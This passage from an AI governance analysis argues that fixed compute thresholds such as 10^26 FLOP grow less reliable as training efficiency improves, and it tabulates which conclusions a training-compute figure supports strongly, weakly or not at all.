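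Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less reliable each year. The compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss has historically fallen 2.8-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls at the same rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced that figure, would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. Meanwhile, more models cross the threshold as budgets grow. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some it was meant to cover.

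Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, but it would also cover more companies. The EU can partly address the problem by designating smaller models on other grounds, though officials have to find those models first. Kaplan's remark about where the compute now goes suggests another option, a threshold on all the compute a company uses for AI development in a year. Companies would find it hard to avoid this threshold by keeping individual runs small. However, it would require broader accounting of compute than the law now does, and it would miss a small firm that copied a stronger model using little compute.

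Even with these adjustments, compute does not measure danger. A compute threshold can still work as a filter if it misses few dangerous models, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer seems to meet that standard.

### Inferences from a compute figure

The table assumes a figure for total training compute, with the developer naming the training stages it covers. If the figure is an outside estimate, every row is less certain, and the wider the estimate's error range, the greater the uncertainty.

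| Inference | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory could not have repeated the run | Strong | The figure converts directly into chips and time |
| The model is above or below a legal threshold | Strong, if the figure covers the stages the law counts | The law sets the threshold in the same unit |
| The model is more capable than one from the same period trained with a thousandth of the compute | Strong | Differences in method and post-training rarely outweigh such a gap |
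| A larger run of the same recipe will have a lower loss | Strong for a moderate increase | Scaling laws predict this well within one dataset and method |
| The model is more capable than a rival's with a third of the compute | Weak | Better methods, data or post-training can easily make up the difference |
| The developer has found better methods | Weak without a comparable loss or score | The same result could come from more compute |
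| The model will reach a given score on one benchmark | Weak, even with the loss | Accuracy also depends on the probability of wrong answers |
| A model below 10^26 FLOP is not at the frontier | None | Anthropic has released frontier models below it |
| The model can or cannot do a particular dangerous task | None | Only a test of that task can show this |
| The model learns efficiently from few examples | None | That requires scores at several data sizes |
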